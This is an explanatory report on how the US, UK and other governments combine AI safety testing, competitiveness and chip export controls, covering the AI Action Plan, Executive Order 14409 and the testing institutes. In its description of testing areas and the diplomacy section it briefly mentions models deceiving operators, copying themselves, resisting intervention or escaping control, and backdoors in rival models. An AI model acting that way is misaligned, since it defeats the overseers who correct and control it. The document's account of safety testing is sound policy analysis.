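# How national AI strategies combine safety research, competitiveness and export controls

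## Background: three aims and the bodies that pursue them

A national AI strategy sets out which AI research a government will fund, which dangers it will guard against, how it will help its own companies, and what it will let foreigners buy. These strategies differ between countries, but governments with a stake in frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) usually combine three aims. The first is safety, which means finding out what harm advanced models could do, either through misuse or by acting on their own, and reducing that danger. The second is competitiveness, which means keeping the country's own AI firms, chipmakers and data centres at or near the front. The third is control over who abroad gets the technology. Governments deny it to rivals and sell it to friendly countries, partly so that those countries do not build on a rival's products.

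The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses all three aims in its chapter on international diplomacy and security. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter includes stricter enforcement of chip controls, government testing of frontier models for national-security risks, and a programme to sell allies packages of American chips, models and applications. The Department of Commerce has a leading role in all three measures.

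### How the aims help and hinder one another

British ministers have long presented safety as a route to growth. A hospital or bank may hesitate to use an AI system that nobody outside the company that built it has examined, and a government examination removes one reason to wait. In a February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers promised that the country's testing institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed its adoption across the economy. This is plausible, but they did not estimate how large the effect would be.

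Safety testing can conflict with competitiveness because a company that gives the government a model before release may have to wait while its competitors do not. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access to models with the strongest cyber capabilities. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

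Export policy can help or hinder either of the other aims. A chipmaker barred from selling in China loses revenue it could have spent on its next design, and Chinese chipmakers gain its customers. But a government that slows a rival may give its own companies time, which they could use for safety testing or for extending their lead.

### What a testing body does

A government model-testing body is a technical team inside the state that runs evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The two that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A full description of the job appears in the British founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. DSIT planned evaluations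 in four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as helping a criminal break into computers or a novice work with dangerous biology or chemistry;
- societal impacts, including manipulation, biased outputs and effects on democracy;
- the strength of safeguards, which testers probe by attacking them;
- loss of control, for example a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

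A typical cyber evaluation records how often a model succeeds at tasks of known difficulty, which testers can measure by the time a human expert would need. Repeating the evaluation with each new model shows a trend. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the British AI minister, reported such a trend from UK AISI. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that pace.

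DSIT gave two reasons for governments to test AI models even though developers test their own. First, in 2023 most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is any good, the tester has to know how the weapon works, and only governments may hold that knowledge.

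The institute has few powers. DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not take responsibility for release decisions. One technical reason for these limits is that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because the testers may not know how to trigger it.

Access is also voluntary. The British government can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees, and most of the developers are American. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading labs to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days, but the institute had no legal power to demand it.

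### What an export control is, and why governments chose chips

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the main agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. An exporter checks whether the item is on the control list, which defines products by technical measurements, whether it needs a licence for that destination, and who will use it and for what. If a licence is required, the exporter applies, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The same chip might therefore need no licence for a Dutch university, need one for a Chinese internet company, and almost certainly be refused one for a Chinese military laboratory.

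Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also require a licence for products made abroad with certain American technology or equipment, even if they never enter the United States. This matters a great deal for chips, because American companies design most of the leading AI processors and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them.

Chip controls in their present form date from 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. BIS officials said that China was using such chips for advanced weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Competition was also part of the context. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in some technologies it was no longer enough for the United States to be a couple of generations ahead, and that it should keep as large a lead as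 it could.

The effect of the 2022 rule depended heavily on how it defined the controlled chips. It applied to a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800. (American regulations now call this product total processing performance, or TPP.) Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, met both conditions. It could perform 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a link of 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it in China without a licence. BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping link speed from the test, and it has rewritten the rules several times since.

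Governments worry about what models can do, but they restrict chips because chips are easier to control than the other things needed to train a frontier model. Training takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the computing power that chips supply. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and skilled people move between countries and publish their work. The trained model is a file, and once a developer has released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, governments cannot recall it. Chips are physical objects that a customs service can count, and a developer needs thousands of them. Very few companies can make them. Supply of the best ones depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. All three companies are based in the United States or in places friendly to it.

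Export controls are imperfect because smugglers can move chips through third countries, and a Chinese company can rent computing power in a data centre abroad without receiving any hardware (remote access). CSET noted that the Action Plan proposed location checks on advanced chips and closer monitoring of buyers to address smuggling.

In October 2022, no government had a dedicated institute for testing frontier models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its export control limits on hardware specifications, which it could look up. It had no official measurements of what models could do at a given level of compute.

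### The testing institutes and their changes of name

The first institute was created thirteen months later. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the UK AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. On 2 November, as world leaders met at the Bletchley Park AI summit, his technology secretary set out the institute's functions in a letter to the House of Lords, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

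The institute grew out of a taskforce that had both tested and promoted AI. The government separated the two jobs but kept both inside DSIT. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the institute took on safety research and evaluations, while the ministry's policy staff remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities.

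The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The American and British institutes later tested models jointly before release, and other countries set up their own bodies, which later formed a network.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's was first, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

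That is only partly right, since DSIT's 2023 plan had included bias, discrimination and effects on democracy. Kyle took bias and freedom of speech out of the remit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to other programmes in his department that would deal with them. He also created a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Loss of control stayed on the agenda, and Kyle warned in the letter that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In the press release announcing the institute's new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates, on using AI to improve public services and grow the economy.

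The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, with a different justification. Days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a draft that kept "safety" in the name and most of the old responsibilities. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint doesn't fit the institute well, since it had worked through guidance and voluntary agreements and had no power to limit anyone.

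CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, focusing on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also gave it tasks more closely tied to international rivalry: assessing the capabilities of adversaries' AI systems, looking for backdoors in them, tracking how widely foreign systems spread, and reporting on the state of international competition. It was also to defend American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of technical standards. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness "above all". The list of tasks supports a milder version of that reading, because Washington, unlike London, did not narrow its institute's work but kept much of it and added these tasks.

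In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate has hardly changed. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI".

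The institutes have moved within government more than their mandates have changed. In July 2026 the British government broke up DSIT and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the promotion of AI in public services, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. The same department therefore still handles both testing and promotion. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Critics fear that politicians could now soften the findings, while others expect the centre to gain standing and perhaps money, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The centre's allocation is only $10 million a year, about an eighth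 of the British institute's budget.

### The route from a test to a decision

If testers find that a new model can carry out a cyberattack that no earlier model could, that technical result has to reach someone who can act on it. In Britain, part of that path is public. Narayan passed the institute's cyber figures to Parliament, and on 29 November 2026 the institute wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). In the United States, a finding can go through NIST to the Commerce Secretary. If the October plan holds, it can also go through the transferred officials to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

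Evaluation results could then inform export licence rules. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both belong to the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told them to coordinate in a 2025 statement. If evaluations showed that Chinese developers were reaching a dangerous capability with chips just below the legal threshold, BIS would have a reason to lower it. If the controls seemed to make no difference to Chinese models, BIS would have a reason to redesign the controls. The British route is longer because the testers are in the Cabinet Office, while the business department issues export licences.

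A result could also shape what a government offers an ally. Officials might leave a model out of an export package until its developer fixed a weakness, or cite a backdoor in a rival's model as a reason to buy American. Governments sometimes offer the knowledge itself, as when Kyle promised in 2025 to share the institute's research with Britain's allies.

The result could also go into a negotiating brief. Evidence that American and Chinese models both escape their operators' control would give diplomats a concrete reason to propose an incident channel, an agreed line for warning each other of a serious AI accident. An estimate of the capability gap, or how many months one country's best models trail the other's, would inform the harder question of how much access to chips the leading side can safely concede.

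## The American plan and the testing of American models

Officials could use test results in all these ways, but the American plan commits them to very few. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is 23 pages of recommendations to federal agencies. It carries the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks (then the President's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The plan starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and it groups its proposals into three pillars.

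Pillar I, on innovation, is the longest. It covers deregulation, open-weight models and the use of AI by companies, civil servants and the armed forces, and it includes two short passages on safety research and evaluations. Pillar II deals with infrastructure, mainly permits for data centres, the electricity grid and chip factories. Pillar III, on international diplomacy and security, has seven headings:

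- Export American AI to allies and partners. The Commerce Department collects proposals from groups of companies for full-stack export packages, and other agencies help to close the deals. The White House feared that countries it failed to supply would turn to rivals.
- Counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. American diplomats oppose "burdensome regulations" in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, along with Chinese companies' efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.
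- Strengthen enforcement of the chip controls. Commerce works with the intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers divert advanced chips, and explores ways of checking a chip's location.
- Plug loopholes in the controls on chipmaking. Commerce writes new rules for the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, because the existing rules mostly cover the complete machines.
- Align protection measures globally. Washington asks allies to copy its controls and not to "backfill", meaning to sell a rival what American firms may not. If they do it anyway, Washington can turn to the foreign direct product rule or to tariffs.
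- Evaluate national-security risks in frontier models.
- Invest in biosecurity. Research institutions with federal funding must get synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the orders and the customers.

The White House wanted enforcement on synthetic DNA "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", but its plan does not require AI developers to submit their models for testing. CAISI tests frontier models "in partnership with" the companies that make them.

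The plan therefore covers exports, chip controls and model tests in the same chapter but does not connect them. None of the recommendations on export controls mentions CAISI or its evaluations. Export packages have to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", but the plan does not specify who writes these or whether a test result counts towards meeting them. BIS could still use CAISI's findings when it sets a chip threshold, but the White House did not ask it to. The closest the plan comes to attaching consequences to test results is a sentence in Pillar I suggesting that regulators might eventually use evaluations when they apply current laws to AI. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by lawyers at the firm Steptoe, interprets this as a hint that a worrying result might lead an existing regulator to act.

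### Why the government tests American models, and who does it

The White House justified these tests by arguing that, because the United States leads, the risks in American models "are likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". A test can therefore serve as an early warning. If CAISI found that an American model could break into a power company's control systems, and Chinese developers were eight months behind, the government would have roughly eight months to help power companies repair their systems before a rival state had a comparable tool.

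This argument doesn't require the government to control releases, since the purpose is to prepare defences, which may be why it suited an administration opposed to regulation. But the warning lasts only as long as the capability gap, and it disappears if a spy steals the model or the developer publishes the weights. The argument also doesn't address the months before the gap closes, when criminals may be able to use the American model itself.

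Most of the work falls to CAISI. In June 2025 Lutnick had given it two main jobs, testing American models for national-security risks and testing adversaries' systems for backdoors. Pillar III confirms both and extends the first to radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI should also recruit leading researchers and keep the government's tests up to date. Despite CAISI's small budget, the White House gave it a part in more than a dozen actions across all three pillars, including writing evaluation guidelines for federal agencies, setting security standards for military data centres and checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

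CAISI gets access to American models through agreements, the earliest of which predate the plan. NIST signed those with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 so that it could receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. By May 2026 a number of companies were sharing their most advanced models with CAISI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). But Kahn added that CAISI's experts may not have access to classified information, or the skill in advanced cyber methods that parts of the national-security establishment have. This is awkward because access to secrets was one of the main reasons for governments to do their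 own testing.

### Safety research, and what the White House removed

The plan includes more safety research than its talk of dominance suggests. It acknowledges that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes a model's behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control (ways to limit the harm a model can do even if it misbehaves) and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. The same fields would get priority in the next national research plan. Other recommendations include a hackathon in which academics look for flaws in AI systems, research on how to measure models, and secure testbeds for trying them in realistic settings.

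The stated reason is largely military. Commanders cannot safely rely on an unpredictable system "where lives are at stake", so progress on these problems would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. Here the goals of safety research and competitiveness do align. But the plan sets no budget for this work, so the list is better evidence of the White House's approval than of its spending.

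The White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the dangers of AI systems. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Under the plan, federal agencies should also buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias".

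Six months before the plan, on the day he took office, Trump rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. In the plan, the White House described that order as a forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime". Without the order, federal testers depended on what companies agreed to show them.

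### Executive Order 14409, step by step

This arrangement came under strain in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so capable at cyberattacks that the company restricted access to it. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared it with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies that make software on which much of the internet runs. The preview argument of 2025 concerned what adversaries might build later, but Mythos was an American model that already existed. Trump responded by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

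Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets up the testing scheme. It gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which defends civilian networks) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Because only cyber capabilities count towards that threshold, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

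The director of the NSA then decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. NIST has a say in designing the scheme but is not listed among those consulted at this stage, and the order does not mention CAISI at all. Kahn, drawing on *The Washington Post*, had described a heated dispute in May over who should be in charge. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Judging by the order's text, the intelligence agencies won the cyber part. The Treasury's prominence is partly explained by the fact that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the government's response to Mythos.

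Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access, under rules protecting the developer's secrets, for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". This period may end well before the public gets the model, though news reports tended to describe it as 30 days before release.

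The government and the developer choose these trusted partners together. The aim is to let organisations that run critical infrastructure use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to check the software flaws that AI systems find and coordinate the patches.

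Section 3(c) limits these provisions by stating that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only stops officials from treating section 3 as a basis for licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, or a later president could sign a different order.

Under the procedure, the developer decides whether to release a model, even after a bad test result. If NSA testers found that a model could take down a regional power grid, they could tell the developer, help pick the partners and start patching, but the developer could still release the model on the planned date. The order links testing only to a decision about who gets a model first and what they repair with it.

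Three days later Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff while ensuring that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The NSA and its sister agencies are therefore customers for the kind of model they test, so they have reason to want the tests done well without delaying the model for long.

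### From 90 days to 30

Some officials had wanted more. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Kahn reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that the President was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". By then officials had a draft of a voluntary scheme, and leading AI companies had received briefings on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it.

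Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off hours before the ceremony. He explained, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026). Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him more fully, adding that the order "could have been a blocker". Some of Nextgov's sources gave a more mundane reason, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Both explanations could be true, but Trump himself gave only the first.

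Accounts differ on who talked Trump out of it. Most say the main part was played by Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised the President. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose a voluntary scheme. He then told Trump that it would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Kahn and others reported similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. But according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, Musk wrote that he had spoken to the President only after the decision and still did not know what was in the order, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had also spoken to him only after the decision.

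The testing section of the executive order Trump signed is almost word for word the same as in the leaked May draft from twelve days earlier, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full. Both versions include the same classified benchmark, the same role for the NSA director and the same ban on reading a licensing requirement into the section. The only substantive change was to shorten government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Companies had pressed for 14, according to press reports that The Standard summarised.

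The draft that Trump refused to sign already made the framework voluntary and included the June text's language against licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cited a source who credited Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the framework voluntary. Another source said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the language against licensing. They may well have won the points on licensing and voluntary participation, but if so, they won them before 21 May. Because of the postponement, the testers lost up to 60 days of access per model. They lost no legal authority, since neither version gave them any.

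Whether 30 days is enough depends on the tests, which are secret. The Congressional Research Service said that the review may be too short to find the risks, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that developers may decline to take part. Scientific American, in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach, while Axios described it as a way to put off deciding on rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the order brought the intelligence agencies into pre-release testing, a change from July 2025, but gave them a third of the time that the May draft had allowed.

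### The unpublished framework

The officials in charge had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working scheme. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. An official confirmed to CBS News that a meeting with industry would follow on 4 August, but gave no details of the framework (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

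Within days, three people familiar with the policy said that the vetting would not apply to open-weight models and would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption fits the Action Plan, in which the White House had promised open models a supportive environment and called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

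The exemption is harder to defend as a safety rule. At the time of the report, open models did not match the best closed ones, so the exemption probably let through few models that would have crossed the threshold. But open models are improving too, and nobody can withdraw them after release. If an American company built an open-weight model with the cyber skills of Mythos, a review before publication would be the government's only chance to prepare, and according to this account the framework does not provide for one.

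Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. More than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking for the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, explained the commercial side of their complaint: the White House had previewed the framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, so the largest firms could plan around rules their challengers had never seen. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the text was still not public.

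Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records, which contained little information. It shared them with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, whose post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) is subtitled "Very partly". The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

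This secrecy makes it hard to establish how the government has used the framework. The one indirect sign is the White House's September request to hold new models back from UK AISI, which implied that American agencies were examining models before release. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the reviews followed the August framework, which models they covered, or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

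Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI had signed a public, voluntary accord at the end of September. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord relies on auditors and company directors to check the companies, whereas the June order relies on the government's own testers.

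### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could impose a lasting testing requirement on the whole industry. In July the Congressional Research Service cited two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, though judging by its title, it seems aimed at discrimination rather than cyberattacks. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, then a discussion draft, would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment and provide for security testing of frontier models.

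In mid-September neither approach was close to becoming law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, called Congress divided and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that no federal law governs how developers build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, and that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong (quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*).

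Voters seem keener than their representatives. In a May poll of Republican voters, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% supported a power to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had also signed a letter that week asking for testing and approval of powerful models.

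### The argument over a voluntary scheme

Under the order, the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then judges which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that this leaves nobody outside with the technical expertise to catch a mistake. Too high a threshold would let a dangerous model skip review, while too low a threshold would delay an ordinary product for a month. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards, and that NIST should publish criteria for trusted partners. No such criteria are public now, so a hospital group or software company that fails to get early access cannot find out why. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor would take time, but these research centres already have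 secure facilities and contracts with the Pentagon.

There is a decent case for keeping the test questions classified, since publishing them would show attackers which techniques the government worries about and let developers train their models to the test. The case for also keeping the procedure secret, including who may take part and how officials choose the partners, is much weaker.

The administration's case for light rules rests mostly on competition with China. In the opening section of the June order, Trump attributed the American lead to talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He returned to the point in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he did not want to give up the American lead, and Garekar found that he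 and his allies regarded the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Sacks had also argued in May that the companies were already cooperating with the government and that a voluntary review might become compulsory.

The argument about China has some force against a 90-day review of every important model, but much less against a 30-day review. A company can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one, and may be able to run its own safety tests at the same time. The delay is also more likely to hurt a cooperating company against American competitors, which can decline to take part, than against Chinese ones. A uniform requirement would remove that disadvantage, but section 3(c) disclaims such a requirement. Sacks's prediction that voluntary steps will turn into law looks reasonable, since the accord that Trump signed in September includes the sentence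 "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Whether that is a reason to avoid voluntary steps depends on what one thinks of the laws.

Critics are right that the scheme itself cannot stop a release, and the President has disclaimed any licensing power. But officials have still restricted models because of what they could do. In May, according to press reports that Kahn relayed, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. In July, the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

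Kahn reported that the government did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI as to Anthropic when OpenAI expanded its access programme for GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, and OpenAI's programme had looser limits than Anthropic's. If the government had based its decision on test scores, it should have responded to the two companies in roughly the same way.

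## How Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India strike the balance

The White House restricted Anthropic's models in 2026 although Congress had passed no law on when officials may do so. The European Union has such a law, and since August 2026 its officials have had the power to demand that a developer withdraw a dangerous model. Britain, Japan and India have no comparable power, and South Korea's is weaker.

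The five strategies differ in what is legally binding, how much public money goes to safety work and how much to growth, who decides when the two conflict, and what happens to a model that does badly in a test.

### Britain's growth plan and its security budget

Britain's national plan is mainly about growth. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) made 50 recommendations on topics such as data centres, skills, public services and support for British AI companies. The government committed to carrying them out, but they place no duties on AI developers.

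By January 2026 ministers had completed 38 of the 50 recommendations in Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. AI now helps with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026). Ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, but the growth figures looked better. DSIT's first-anniversary infographic, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), counted £68 billion of pledged investment and five AI Growth Zones, the areas ministers have chosen for new data centres. National AI computing capacity had risen in a year from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations a second), against a 2030 target of 420. Even some of the regulatory work had a commercial purpose. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) lists a consultation on an "AI Growth Lab", in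 which companies could get quicker approval for AI products.

Public spending in October 2026 leaned the other way. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced four security programmes:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- an additional £120 million for UK AISI;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
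- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents in cyber defence.

These add up to £415 million, two thirds of the £621 million that EconoTimes found itemised in the package (*UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). The rest included £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. On Budget day four days later, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

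Two thirds of the money is for security, but only about a fifth of the itemised total, UK AISI's £120 million, pays for testing what models can do. Most of the security money will help Britain withstand attacks that use AI, whoever built the model. The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than the Treasury is putting into the whole biosecurity programme. UK AISI tests both companies' models, so the credits give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with them.

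### The frontier AI bill

Ministers once agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, according to SCL's summary of their reply to the Commons science committee, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. They promised to consult shortly on rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put the testing institute on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited press reports that the bill would also make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding.

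Ministers' answers to Parliament then became steadily vaguer. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, was still refining the proposals and promised a consultation "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When a member asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, the UK Parliament record shows. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan giving much the same answer in April 2026 to a question about independent safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive capabilities.

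Regulating at the point of use means a health regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This suits a diagnostic tool or a credit-scoring system, but not a frontier model that can break into computer networks, because the attacker is not a regulated business and the danger exists before anyone uses the model for a particular purpose.

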